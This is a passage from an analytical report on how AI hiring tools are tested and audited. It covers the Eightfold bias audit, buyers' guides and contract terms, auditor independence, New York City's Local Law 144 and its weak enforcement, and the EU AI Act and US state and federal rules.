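The auditor can run the tests (direct assessment) or check tests that the vendor has run or commissioned (indirect verification). Indirect verification is cheaper, especially for a vendor with hundreds of models, but BABL AI's staff acknowledge that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping.

One set of 14 criteria for audits under New York City's bias audit law relies on indirect verification. Eight concern the calculation of impact ratios, which is all the law explicitly requires. Three cover whether someone at the vendor is responsible for the risk of bias, and three cover whether the vendor has assessed that risk. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, likewise distinguish an audit of a system from an audit of the internal controls of the organisation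 behind it. The two can inform each other. If the vendor's risk assessment shows that recruiters mostly contact people on the first page of results, the auditor checking the impact ratios should ask whether the ratios take that into account.

### BABL AI's audit of Eightfold

Eightfold sells software that compares a candidate's skills and experience with a role and produces a match score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) gave Eightfold a pass for impact ratios, governance and risk assessment. Another company, TruEra, had tested the model around March 2023 on applications for American jobs with Eightfold's customers. BABL AI inspected documents and samples of the data, interviewed Eightfold's employees and watched parts of the analysis.

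A match score doesn't accept or reject anyone by itself, so the test used a "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median. The table leaves out the smaller groups, whose ratios were also above 0.8.

| Group | Applications | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9,648,008 | 51.4% | 1.00 |
| Women | 6,547,547 | 50.8% | 0.99 |
| Black | 1,651,611 | 69.3% | 1.00 |
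| Asian | 3,718,642 | 69.1% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic | 1,033,761 | 61.9% | 0.89 |
| White | 3,656,609 | 61.1% | 0.88 |
| Black women | 1,108,661 | 72.4% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 496,150 | 62.8% | 0.87 |
| White women | 1,441,947 | 60.1% | 0.83 |

With so many applications, chance cannot explain much of these differences. The numbers therefore show that, across all customers combined, the software did not give Black applicants or women markedly fewer high scores than others, but they show little else.

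An employer can conclude little about its own vacancies because the data combine different jobs and industries. As the pymetrics records showed, the total can look reassuring even when individual positions have large gaps. Customers can also change the job title, required skills, seniority and wording of the job description, all of which can affect the score. The tested settings were those "used by unknown employment decision-makers of multiple clients in multiple industries".

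The median is also an unrealistically low pass mark for an employer with hundreds of applicants. If the employer raised the mark until only 10% of Black women passed, about 5% of white women would pass, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.83 to 0.53. This estimate is based on the rates in the table and assumes that scores roughly follow bell curves of equal width.

Some of the published details are puzzling. The table's figures, with the smaller groups added, put about 65% of applications with a known race above the median score, but no more than half of a set of scores can lie above its own median. The calculation may have included scores equal to the median, which would be common with half-point steps, or used the median of a different set of applications. BABL AI doesn't explain the discrepancy. One criterion requires data from within a year of the test, but the data began in January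 2021, so about 14 of the 24 months of data were too old. BABL AI marked this criterion as passed without explanation, though it may have applied the limit only to the newest records.

BABL AI's scope did not include certifying the model as free of bias or deciding whether the law covers it, and nobody calculated impact ratios for age, disability or seven other protected characteristics. The criteria don't cover whether people with higher match scores do the job better. The evidence that Eightfold had completed a risk assessment was minutes from a workshop and conversations with some of the attendees, so a buyer can't judge the quality of that assessment from a "pass".

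### What buyers' guides asked for in 2024 and 2026

The British guide sets out steps for an employer buying and using a hiring tool. Before approaching suppliers, the employer decides what problem it wants to solve and assesses whom a tool might harm. During procurement, it asks for evidence, including bias audits, performance tests and a model card (a standard summary of a model's purpose, training data and known limits). It then runs a pilot with a varied group of users and job seekers, repeats its impact assessment for the product it bought, and plans adjustments for disabled applicants. Once the tool is live, the employer keeps testing it and gives applicants a way to contest decisions.

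The department illustrates these checks with invented cases. In one, a ranking tool performs 20% worse in the pilot than it did during procurement, and the supplier suspects that the cause is how the employer labels its data. A pilot is a good way to find such faults because the tool runs in the employer's own setting, whereas the earlier tests may have used only a sample of the employer's data, or none.

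In another case, a supplier claims that its interview transcription tool is 97% accurate for native English speakers. A test on native and non-native speakers gives 95%, and the employer buys the tool because human transcribers manage 90%. The employer should have asked for separate results for each group first. If native speakers spoke four-fifths of the words and the tool was 97% accurate for them, it was only 87% accurate for the others, which is worse than the human transcribers.

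The department also advises employers without technical staff to let the supplier set up the performance tests. This is practical, but it means the supplier helps judge its own product. The employer should at least choose the test applications and pass criteria, and keep the correct answers from the supplier until the tests are finished.

The Future of Privacy Forum's earlier guide, from 2023, dealt mainly with tools that predict or score. By August 2026 the software had changed, and Gray and Rice add systems that write candidate summaries, conduct interviews or act as agents, which carry out several steps with little human involvement. They want testers to run the same case repeatedly, look for invented facts, and try inputs designed to manipulate the system. Tests of an agent must also cover what it can do and which other systems it can access. An agent that arranges interviews may read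 applicants' records and send emails, so a tester should check whether it could reveal one candidate's details to another.

They also ask employers to decide how much authority to give a system for each action. An agent may send alerts by itself, while a system that ranks candidates only advises the person who decides. The whole workflow also needs testing, because an action that needs no approval can undermine one that does. If an agent ranks candidates and invites the top ones to interview, the interviews may already be scheduled before a recruiter approves the shortlist.

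Experts from LinkedIn, Workday and two other companies that sell HR software contributed to the 2026 guide. Their involvement may help explain why the guide gives practical detail on sharing information, and why it recommends that vendors test for bias only "to the extent reasonably feasible". Like the British guide, it is voluntary.

### What to ask for in a contract

A buyer has the most influence before it signs a contract. Gray and Rice recommend that contracts cover the information and cooperation needed for testing, and the studies in earlier sections suggest other terms to include.

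| Ask the vendor for | What the employer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Test access to the version on offer, with the employer's settings | Try past or synthetic applications before any real applicant meets the tool |
| Intended and prohibited uses, known limits and groups not covered by validation | Rule out a tool that nobody has tested on similar applicants |
| Validation results and impact ratios for each customer separately | See whether a good average hides failures |
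| Every applicant's score, with its date and model version | Compare scores with job performance later |
| Notice of changes to the model, prompts or thresholds, and time to retest | Avoid relying on evidence about a different system |
| Storage of old versions and the data needed to rerun them | Investigate a complaint about last year's decisions |
| Access for an auditor of the employer's choice, and the full report | Check the vendor's claims independently |
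| Prompt news of serious incidents, and help if a regulator asks questions | Protect applicants and answer for its own decisions |
| The right to suspend or end the contract if the tool fails agreed criteria | Act on a bad result without paying for the rest of the term |

An employer that wants the vendor's data has to offer something in return, usually records of later job performance, with names removed and a limit on how the vendor may use them. If neither side will share its data with the other, an outside assessor can receive both sets under a confidentiality agreement and report only the results.

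An employer that fills five posts a year won't have the bargaining power to get all of this. It can still ask for a trial account and the vendor's existing studies. If the vendor refuses both, the employer has good reason to look for another one.

### Who pays, who sets the criteria and who sees the result?

In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* (2021), Alex Engler argues that auditors can't easily afford to lose the vendors that hire them, so which auditors stay in business will depend on their ability to sell audits, whatever their professional standards. Engler compares the Northeastern audit of pymetrics with one that HireVue bought from ORCAA, a consultancy. ORCAA examined the documents for one assessment and discussed improvements with staff and outsiders, but did not analyse HireVue's data or models. Engler writes that HireVue then misrepresented the findings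 in a press release and required anyone who wanted to read the report to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Both auditors took money from the vendor, but the university had other income and did the more thorough job. Two cases are too few to prove that income made the difference, and ORCAA and the university had also agreed to do different work. Still, an auditor paid by the vendor has an incentive to please it. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but Engler names three pressures that help keep them honest: investors who lose money when an audit is wrong, shared professional standards, and the threat of lawsuits or government action. He found almost none of these in algorithm auditing. A company seldom collapses because its hiring tool discriminates, and the people the tool harms rarely find out.

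Engler proposes that the vendor pay the auditor before seeing any findings and have no other financial relationship with it. The auditor would examine a representative sample of models, with unrestricted access to enough data, code or trained models to test them directly, and would look for signs of manipulation. It could publish everything except trade secrets agreed in advance.

Auditors accept much of this criticism. BABL AI's staff defend letting the audited company pay, provided there are strict safeguards, because this is normal in finance. In the Eightfold report, BABL AI states that its fee did not depend on the outcome. But its staff write that little prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass, and that vendors can shop around for a favourable opinion. An auditor who adopts stricter rules on independence than the law requires therefore risks losing business. The remedies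 BABL AI's staff propose include public criteria, trained and accredited auditors, and regulators with the power to enforce the rules.

A fee that doesn't depend on the result removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor chosen by the vendor still has a reason to please the vendor so that it is hired again. Letting a regulator or the buyer choose the auditor would reduce the conflict more, even if the vendor still paid. Employers that use the same vendor can approximate this by jointly commissioning one audit and sharing the cost.

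The choice of criteria can matter more than the auditor's fee, since an honest auditor who checks only impact ratios would usually pass a tool that selects candidates at random. BABL AI's staff say that their method depends on the law or standard behind it, and that a badly drafted law or standard can turn the audit into a checklist exercise. An employer can avoid this by setting its own claims and pass criteria before anyone sees a result, and giving them to the auditor.

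Gray and Rice note that companies may conduct assessments under attorney-client privilege so that they feel confident enough to look for problems, since privilege can keep the findings out of court. Staff may well test more candidly if a plaintiff can't quote what they find. But a buyer that sees only the published summary may never learn about a failed test. A workable compromise is to give buyers the methods, full results and unresolved faults in confidence, and to publish the main figures and limits for applicants.

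### How banks check their own models

Banks face the same problem with models used to decide who gets a loan. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other agencies in April 2026, replaced US guidance from 2011. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

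Validators examine whether the model's design makes sense and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. Validation generally comes before first use. If a bank needs to use a model before it has been validated, the regulators suggest telling users about the model's limits, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. Internal auditors check that the validation process is rigorous rather than validating each model again.

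The Federal Reserve's advice on bought models is especially useful for employers. Even if a vendor withholds its code and data, a bank should learn how the model works, test its performance and document any customisation. An employer could appoint an analyst who had no part in choosing the hiring tool and give her authority to delay its launch. She needn't work in a separate department, since the Federal Reserve gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the reviewer's place in the organisation.

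The bank model has limits for this purpose. The regulators define model risk as possible financial harm, so a validator who follows that definition might overlook a wrongly refused borrower if the bank lost little profit. Compliance is also voluntary, and the guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing, although they still expect banks to choose suitable controls for these tools. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says the agency plans to ask for information on how banks use them. For now, a bank that buys a hiring tool built on a language model has no detailed procedure from its regulators to follow.

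## Has New York City's bias audit law worked?

New York City has gone further than the bank regulators by requiring one kind of assessment. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. So far the law has produced few public audits, and most of those reveal little about any one employer's hiring.

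### What the law requires

The law places duties on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool. It covers jobs based at least part of the time at an office in the city and remote jobs attached to such an office. Vendors have no duties, though a vendor may arrange an audit that its customers share.

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rules that followed require the auditor to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and for combinations of the two, using either selection rates or the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary on its careers page with the audit's date, the source of the data, the figures for each group and the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. It must also post the date it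 started using the tool.

Employers must give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that they will use such a tool, and of the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request another selection process, but the rules don't require employers to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) therefore overstates applicants' rights when it describes a right to "opt out" by making such a request. Disabled applicants may still have a right to an adjustment under other laws.

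The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year.

The law does not require anyone to check whether high scorers do the job better, whether the tool suits the vacancy, or whether it disadvantages older or disabled applicants. It also sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of the city's worked examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The share scoring above the median is 64.2% for Hispanic applicants and 37.5% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.58. The ratio for Asian women compared with Hispanic men is 0.33. An employer that published those figures would meet the audit requirement and could keep using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms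 in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action in response to audit results. Laws against discrimination still apply, so the figures could help someone sue the employer.

### How an employer can decide that the law does not apply

The law covers software that scores, classifies, ranks or recommends people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. It exempts sourcing tools that search for people who have not applied. It also exempts fixed rules written entirely by a person, because it applies only when a computer at least partly chooses the inputs and their weights.

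The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rules, this is true only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other single factor
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

Suppose two retailers buy the same coding exercise and weight it so similarly that applicants would hardly notice the difference. The first needs an audit because it gives the score a weight of 40%, and the résumé and a phone call 30% each. The second gives the score and the résumé 35% each and the call 30%, so it doesn't need an audit, because the score does not outweigh every other factor.

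Few recruiters use written percentages to weigh applications. An employer can say that its staff consider the whole application, and an outsider will struggle to prove otherwise. The employer may even believe this, but in the experiment with 528 volunteers, people made every choice themselves and still copied a moderately biased tool almost exactly. An employer that rejects low scorers without reading their applications can't make the same claim, since it relies on the tool's output alone.

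### Whose applicants the audit covers

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of real applicants whom the tool has assessed. The alternative is test data, which means any other data, including data on invented applicants. The data an employer may rely on depends on how long it has used the tool.

| Employer's situation | Data the audit may use |
|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Other employers' records, or test data |
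| Has used it, but has too few records | Pooled records that include its own, or test data |
| Has enough records | Its own records, or pooled records that include them |

An employer planning to use a tool for the first time can therefore comply without testing it on any of its own applicants. DCWP does not require the other employers' records to come from similar jobs, so the online retailer could choose backend engineers with a tool audited on applications for warehouse work. In later years the retailer would have to contribute its own records, but they might be a tiny share of the data. If it added 3,000 applications to a pool of 16 million, about the size of Eightfold's, they would make up about one in every 5,300.

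DCWP lets the auditor decide how many records are enough and sets no standards for test data. It forbids auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex from other information. This avoids one source of error but leaves large gaps in the data wherever applicants decline to answer.

### What 155 students found on employers' websites

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships.

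| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in the city | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The list included employers that the researchers already knew had posted an audit, which probably pushed the total up. But the search also undercounted, because the students did not apply for jobs and so could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers found two more audits when they emailed the employers.

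Only 14 of the 267 employers posted an audit, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 267 used a tool that the law covers. If 10% did, the compliance rate was about 50%, and if 60% did, it was under 10%. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." One employer posted an audit along with a long disclaimer arguing that the law did not apply to its tool.

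The search also tested whether publishing audits helps applicants, who are supposed to use them to decide where to apply. Students who found nothing had clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. The audits that students did find were usually PDFs of tables with hardly any explanation. Someone applying for 20 jobs is unlikely to do this much work for each one.

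### What the published audits contain

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, which took six people hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, containing 116 audits, each for a particular tool and position. The reports covered about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

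Wright and colleagues found that nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio that low in 53% of audits. Much of the difference may arise because the first figure counts ratios and the second counts audits. A full audit has up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 3% of all ratios were below 0.8 and scattered at random, about half of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one.

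Some low ratios also occur by chance. The city's worked example for a selection tool includes a group of only 17 people. Even if such a group's true selection rate were 50%, the same as the top group's, its ratio would fall below 0.8 about one time in six. The 53% is therefore weak evidence of discrimination. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone. The pymetrics records show a similar pattern.

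Missing information could change the results in either direction. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a of a group's n known applicants passed, and x other applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

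a ÷ (n + x) and (a + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose 450 of 1,000 applicants known to be Black pass, the top group's rate is 50%, and 200 applicants did not give their race. The reported ratio is 0.90. If all 200 were Black and failed, it would be 0.75, and if all 200 were Black and passed, it would be 1.08. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants can't all belong to every group at once. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both percentages show how many ratios could be below 0.8, and the true ratios may be much better.

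Test data appeared in 16% of the reports, and auditors' methods varied widely. Some auditors generated the applicants' scores at random, so their results may have had nothing to do with how the tool treats people. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

Audits are often hard to match to a vacancy. Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in 62% of the audits, and in 86% they could not find the date of first use, which the law requires employers to publish. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share some underlying results, which the rules on pooling allow. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool, but the law does not require them to say so.

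### How the city enforced it

DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received few. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time told the city council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. When the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public helpline, to make complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and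 gains from stricter enforcement.) The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

The Comptroller then rechecked 32 companies whose published audits DCWP had already reviewed, and found at least 17 possible violations where DCWP had found one problem. The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped. Since all 32 companies came from lists of employers that had posted audits, they were probably among the more willing to comply. The Comptroller's count excludes any employers that should have posted an audit but did not.

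DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the possible violations the Comptroller had found. The refusals matter more than the promises, because handling complaints better will do little about employers that nobody complains about.

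The agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine stressed enforcing existing laws on AI in a speech in autumn 2026. However, much of the agency's recent work concerns prices, subscriptions and customer service, so it will have to divide its attention between these and hiring tools. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees, which may help a later reform but does not change what employers must do.

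### Why so few employers publish an audit

Of the 26 employers that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law does not cover them. Some were surely right, since many companies use AI only to write advertisements or schedule interviews. But 26 replies are few, and an employer that knew it was breaking the law would be unlikely to admit it in a reply.

Auditors have told researchers that other employers accepted that the law covered their tool and paid for an audit, but then did not post it. Fear of lawsuits explains these cases. Wright and colleagues point out that a published ratio below 0.8 could attract a discrimination claim and that no federal rule protects an employer for having disclosed it. They also know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8, although it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

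Weak enforcement makes both choices cheap. If an employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying the theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, its expected fine is $5,475 a year. A single discrimination case could cost far more, so a cautious lawyer might well advise keeping a bad audit private. The same employer would also see little risk in interpreting "substantially assist" in its own favor.

The law's definition of a covered tool is probably the largest obstacle to knowing what is going on, and weak enforcement is probably the main reason employers can exploit it. Legal risk seems to have its largest effect on which audits employers publish. If employers publish good results and withhold bad ones, the published ratios will make the tools in use look better than they are. Auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. This is an impression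 from people who sell audits, but they have seen results that nobody else has.

A new count of published audits could test the legal explanation. The federal government has turned against the legal doctrine that makes low ratios risky for employers, although the statute and private lawsuits remain. If fear of federal action was keeping employers from publishing audits, more of them should be publishing now. Gerchick and colleagues stopped collecting audits in November 2024, too early to detect such a change.

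### Did the law prompt testing in private?

The best defence of the law is that its effects go beyond the public audits. It created a paying market for auditors, and the unpublished audits show that employers tested more than they disclosed. Without the law, Eightfold's customers might never have seen the company's impact ratios. An employer that gets a bad result in private may also change the tool or its pass mark without outsiders knowing.

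It is plausible that the law led employers to test their hiring tools and act on bad results, but the evidence supports only the testing. Nobody has shown what employers did about bad results, and they were not required to do anything. Some of the testing would have happened anyway, since pymetrics opened its code to outside auditors in 2020, before the city passed the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but kept them elsewhere. Whether its New York applicants are better off depends on the recruiters who replaced the software, and the law does not require anyone to audit them. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced or increased discrimination.

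Several of the law's faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the agency before using a tool, and the agency to keep all audits on one public page. The city could also require every employer that uses hiring software but considers it exempt to sign a statement saying so and explaining how much weight it gives the software's output. Inspectors would then have a list to check and could tell whether an employer without an audit had claimed an exemption.

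Employers would have less reason to hide bad audit results if they could file them confidentially and had a few months to fix the tool. But applicants would lose the little they can see now, and oversight would depend more on the city's reviewers, who missed most of the problems that the Comptroller found. Because the law forced employers to post their audits online, researchers were able to learn that some auditors had tested tools on random numbers.

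## What do European and American laws require before use?

Outside New York City, few laws require anyone to test a hiring tool before using it. The European Union's AI Act will require testing, but its duties for hiring tools start only in December 2027. In the United States, an employer can usually use an untested tool, though it may want test results later if a rejected applicant sues. The table shows the law as of December 2026.

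| Law | When it applies to hiring tools | Is testing before use required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | From 2 December 2027 | Yes, by the provider |
| Title VII (US federal law) | Now | No, but proof of validity is a defence |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | From 1 January 2027 | No |
| California's civil rights rules | Since October 2025 | No, but courts may consider it as evidence |
| California's privacy rules | In stages from January 2026 | No, but some employers must assess the risks |
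| Illinois's Human Rights Act | AI provisions since January 2026 | No, but it helps an employer avoid a violation |

### Why most hiring tools are high-risk in the EU

The AI Act, adopted in June 2024, regulates a system mainly according to its "intended purpose", meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider has in mind and describes in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. A vendor whose advertising promises to find "the best backend engineers" has therefore described a recruitment tool, even if its manual calls the score a training aid. An employer that sets up an ordinary chatbot to screen résumés can become the provider, because it has given the chatbot a new purpose.

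The Act's list of high-risk uses, the European Union's *Annex III High-risk AI systems referred to in Article 6(2)* (2024), includes recruiting and selecting people. It specifically mentions targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The Act's *Recital 57* says this is because such systems can appreciably affect people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers.

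A provider can claim an exemption for a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. Providers decide this themselves and must document their reasons, as the law firm Lewis Silkin explains in *AI recruitment*. Software that only finds a free hour for an interview might qualify. A résumé screener almost certainly won't, because the exemption never covers profiling, which includes automatically evaluating how well a person is likely to work. The European Commission gives the example of a system that recommends jobseekers to employers, which can't be exempt because its recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still in draft when the law firm Paul, Weiss described them and the Act's 2026 amendment.

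The EU's definition is harder to avoid than New York's. A New York employer can avoid the audit by giving a tool's score no more weight than the résumé, but in the EU a tool sold for evaluating candidates is high-risk no matter how much weight its customers give the score.

The Act bans some tools. Since February 2025, employers may not use AI to infer people's emotions at work from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission reads this ban as covering job applicants.

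### What the provider must do before selling the tool

The provider has to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in the intended use and in any misuse it can reasonably foresee. For example, a provider that sells a tool for ranking applications to help employers decide which to read first can easily foresee that a busy employer will reject the bottom half unread. The provider must consider that use even if its manual forbids it.

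The provider must test the tool before it goes on sale, using metrics and thresholds defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose. These are similar to the table of claims and pass criteria that the online retailer drew up for its coding exercise. The important difference is that the provider chooses the thresholds, and the Act sets no minimum for the impact ratio or the correlation with job performance.

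The data used to build and test the tool must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people it will assess in the setting where it will be used. The provider must also check for biases that could lead to discrimination. Pymetrics tested its models on thousands of volunteers from many occupations. Under the Act, a vendor that did the same would have to consider whether those volunteers resembled the applicants its customers would screen.

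Checking for racial bias requires data on race or ethnic origin, which European privacy law tightly restricts. The EU AI Act originally gave providers of high-risk systems limited permission to use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extended the legal basis for this work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This helps, but assessors still need applicants who are willing to state their ethnic origin.

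The provider must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. The Act does not expressly stop a vendor from measuring only how often its tool agrees with recruiters, without testing whether high scorers do the job better. A buyer should therefore check which outcome the accuracy figure refers to.

Other duties concern what happens after the sale. The system must keep logs, and its technical documentation must let the authorities judge whether it complies. Its design must allow people to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. This last requirement is sensible, but the experiment with 528 volunteers suggested that awareness offers only weak protection.

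### Providers mostly assess themselves

For hiring systems such as ordinary résumé screeners, the provider carries out the official check, called a conformity assessment, itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that it designed the product as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE conformity mark, and registers the system in an EU database. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor.

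Under self-assessment, the provider can see the code and training data and can fix a fault before anyone buys the product. Requiring an outside assessor for every screener would create a lot of work for a profession that, as auditors themselves admit, has few shared standards. But the company that decides whether the product passes also profits from selling it. Regulators can demand the documentation, and a breach of these duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Applicants and most buyers will see only the instructions and the public register.

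Technical standards could make self-assessment stricter by specifying how providers should test. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it can presume they meet the requirements it covers. According to the law firm Cobalt, these standards, the conformity assessment systems and the Commission's guidelines were all still unfinished in summer 2026.

That was the main argument for postponing the duties. The amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026), six days before the original deadline of 2 August. Duties for hiring and other stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and duties for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish its standards.

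The delay leaves applicants without the Act's protection for another 16 months. It is reasonable not to fine a company for failing to follow standards that don't exist yet, but companies can do much of what the Act requires without a European standard. Personnel psychologists have published methods for validating tests for decades, and a company can check in an afternoon whether a system gives the same résumé the same score twice.

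### What employers in the EU must do

An employer using a high-risk tool must follow the provider's instructions and have competent, trained people oversee it. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. It must monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it appears to pose a serious risk. It must tell applicants that it is using the tool, and tell its own workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. An applicant seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

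None of this requires a private employer to validate the tool on its own applicants. The Act does require some deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. These are mainly public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A bank must therefore make this assessment before using AI to score borrowers, but usually not before using it to score job applicants.

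Some obligations already apply under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, so an employer that waits until December 2027 to begin its paperwork is probably late. The regulation requires an employer to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts using automated evaluation as the basis for decisions that significantly affect people. It also restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

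### Colorado repealed its law before it began

In the United States, Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" by high-risk systems. All but some small employers would have had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, covering the system's purpose and intended uses, data, risk of discrimination, known limits and performance metrics.

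Colorado's original AI law never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

Colorado's new law drops the impact assessments and focuses on documentation, notice to the people affected and human review. From 1 January 2027, it covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, including decisions about jobs. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI could still delay the start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines the technology broadly, to include rankings, scores and recommendations. A score weighted at 35%, low enough to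 avoid an audit in New York, could well count as material in Colorado, though no court has ruled on this yet.

Supporters of the change can argue that the 2024 law was costly and vague. An employer would have had to foresee discrimination by software it hadn't built, with little guidance on how much care was reasonable. When Polis signed that law, he objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, and he asked the legislature to reconsider it. *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, from CBS News, reports that the replacement had broad bipartisan support. The new law also gives applicants protections they can use, such as a notice and a person to appeal to.

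The case against it is that these rights help one applicant at a time, after the tool has already affected her application. She can correct a missing qualification, but she can't see that the tool passes far fewer people of her race, and the reviewer may not see it either. An impact assessment could have caught the problem earlier if the employer ran real tests. But a long document with little evidence could have satisfied the 2024 law, so Colorado gave up only the possibility of better testing.

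A new provision of the law voids contract clauses that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). Neither the vendor nor the retailer can shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other, so both have a reason to test.

### The 1978 Guidelines and the Justice Department

No federal statute in the United States requires an employer to test a hiring tool before use. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and Congress wrote liability for disparate impact into the statute in 1991. An employer can therefore break the law without intending to discriminate if it uses a hiring method that has an adverse impact on a protected group and cannot justify that method.

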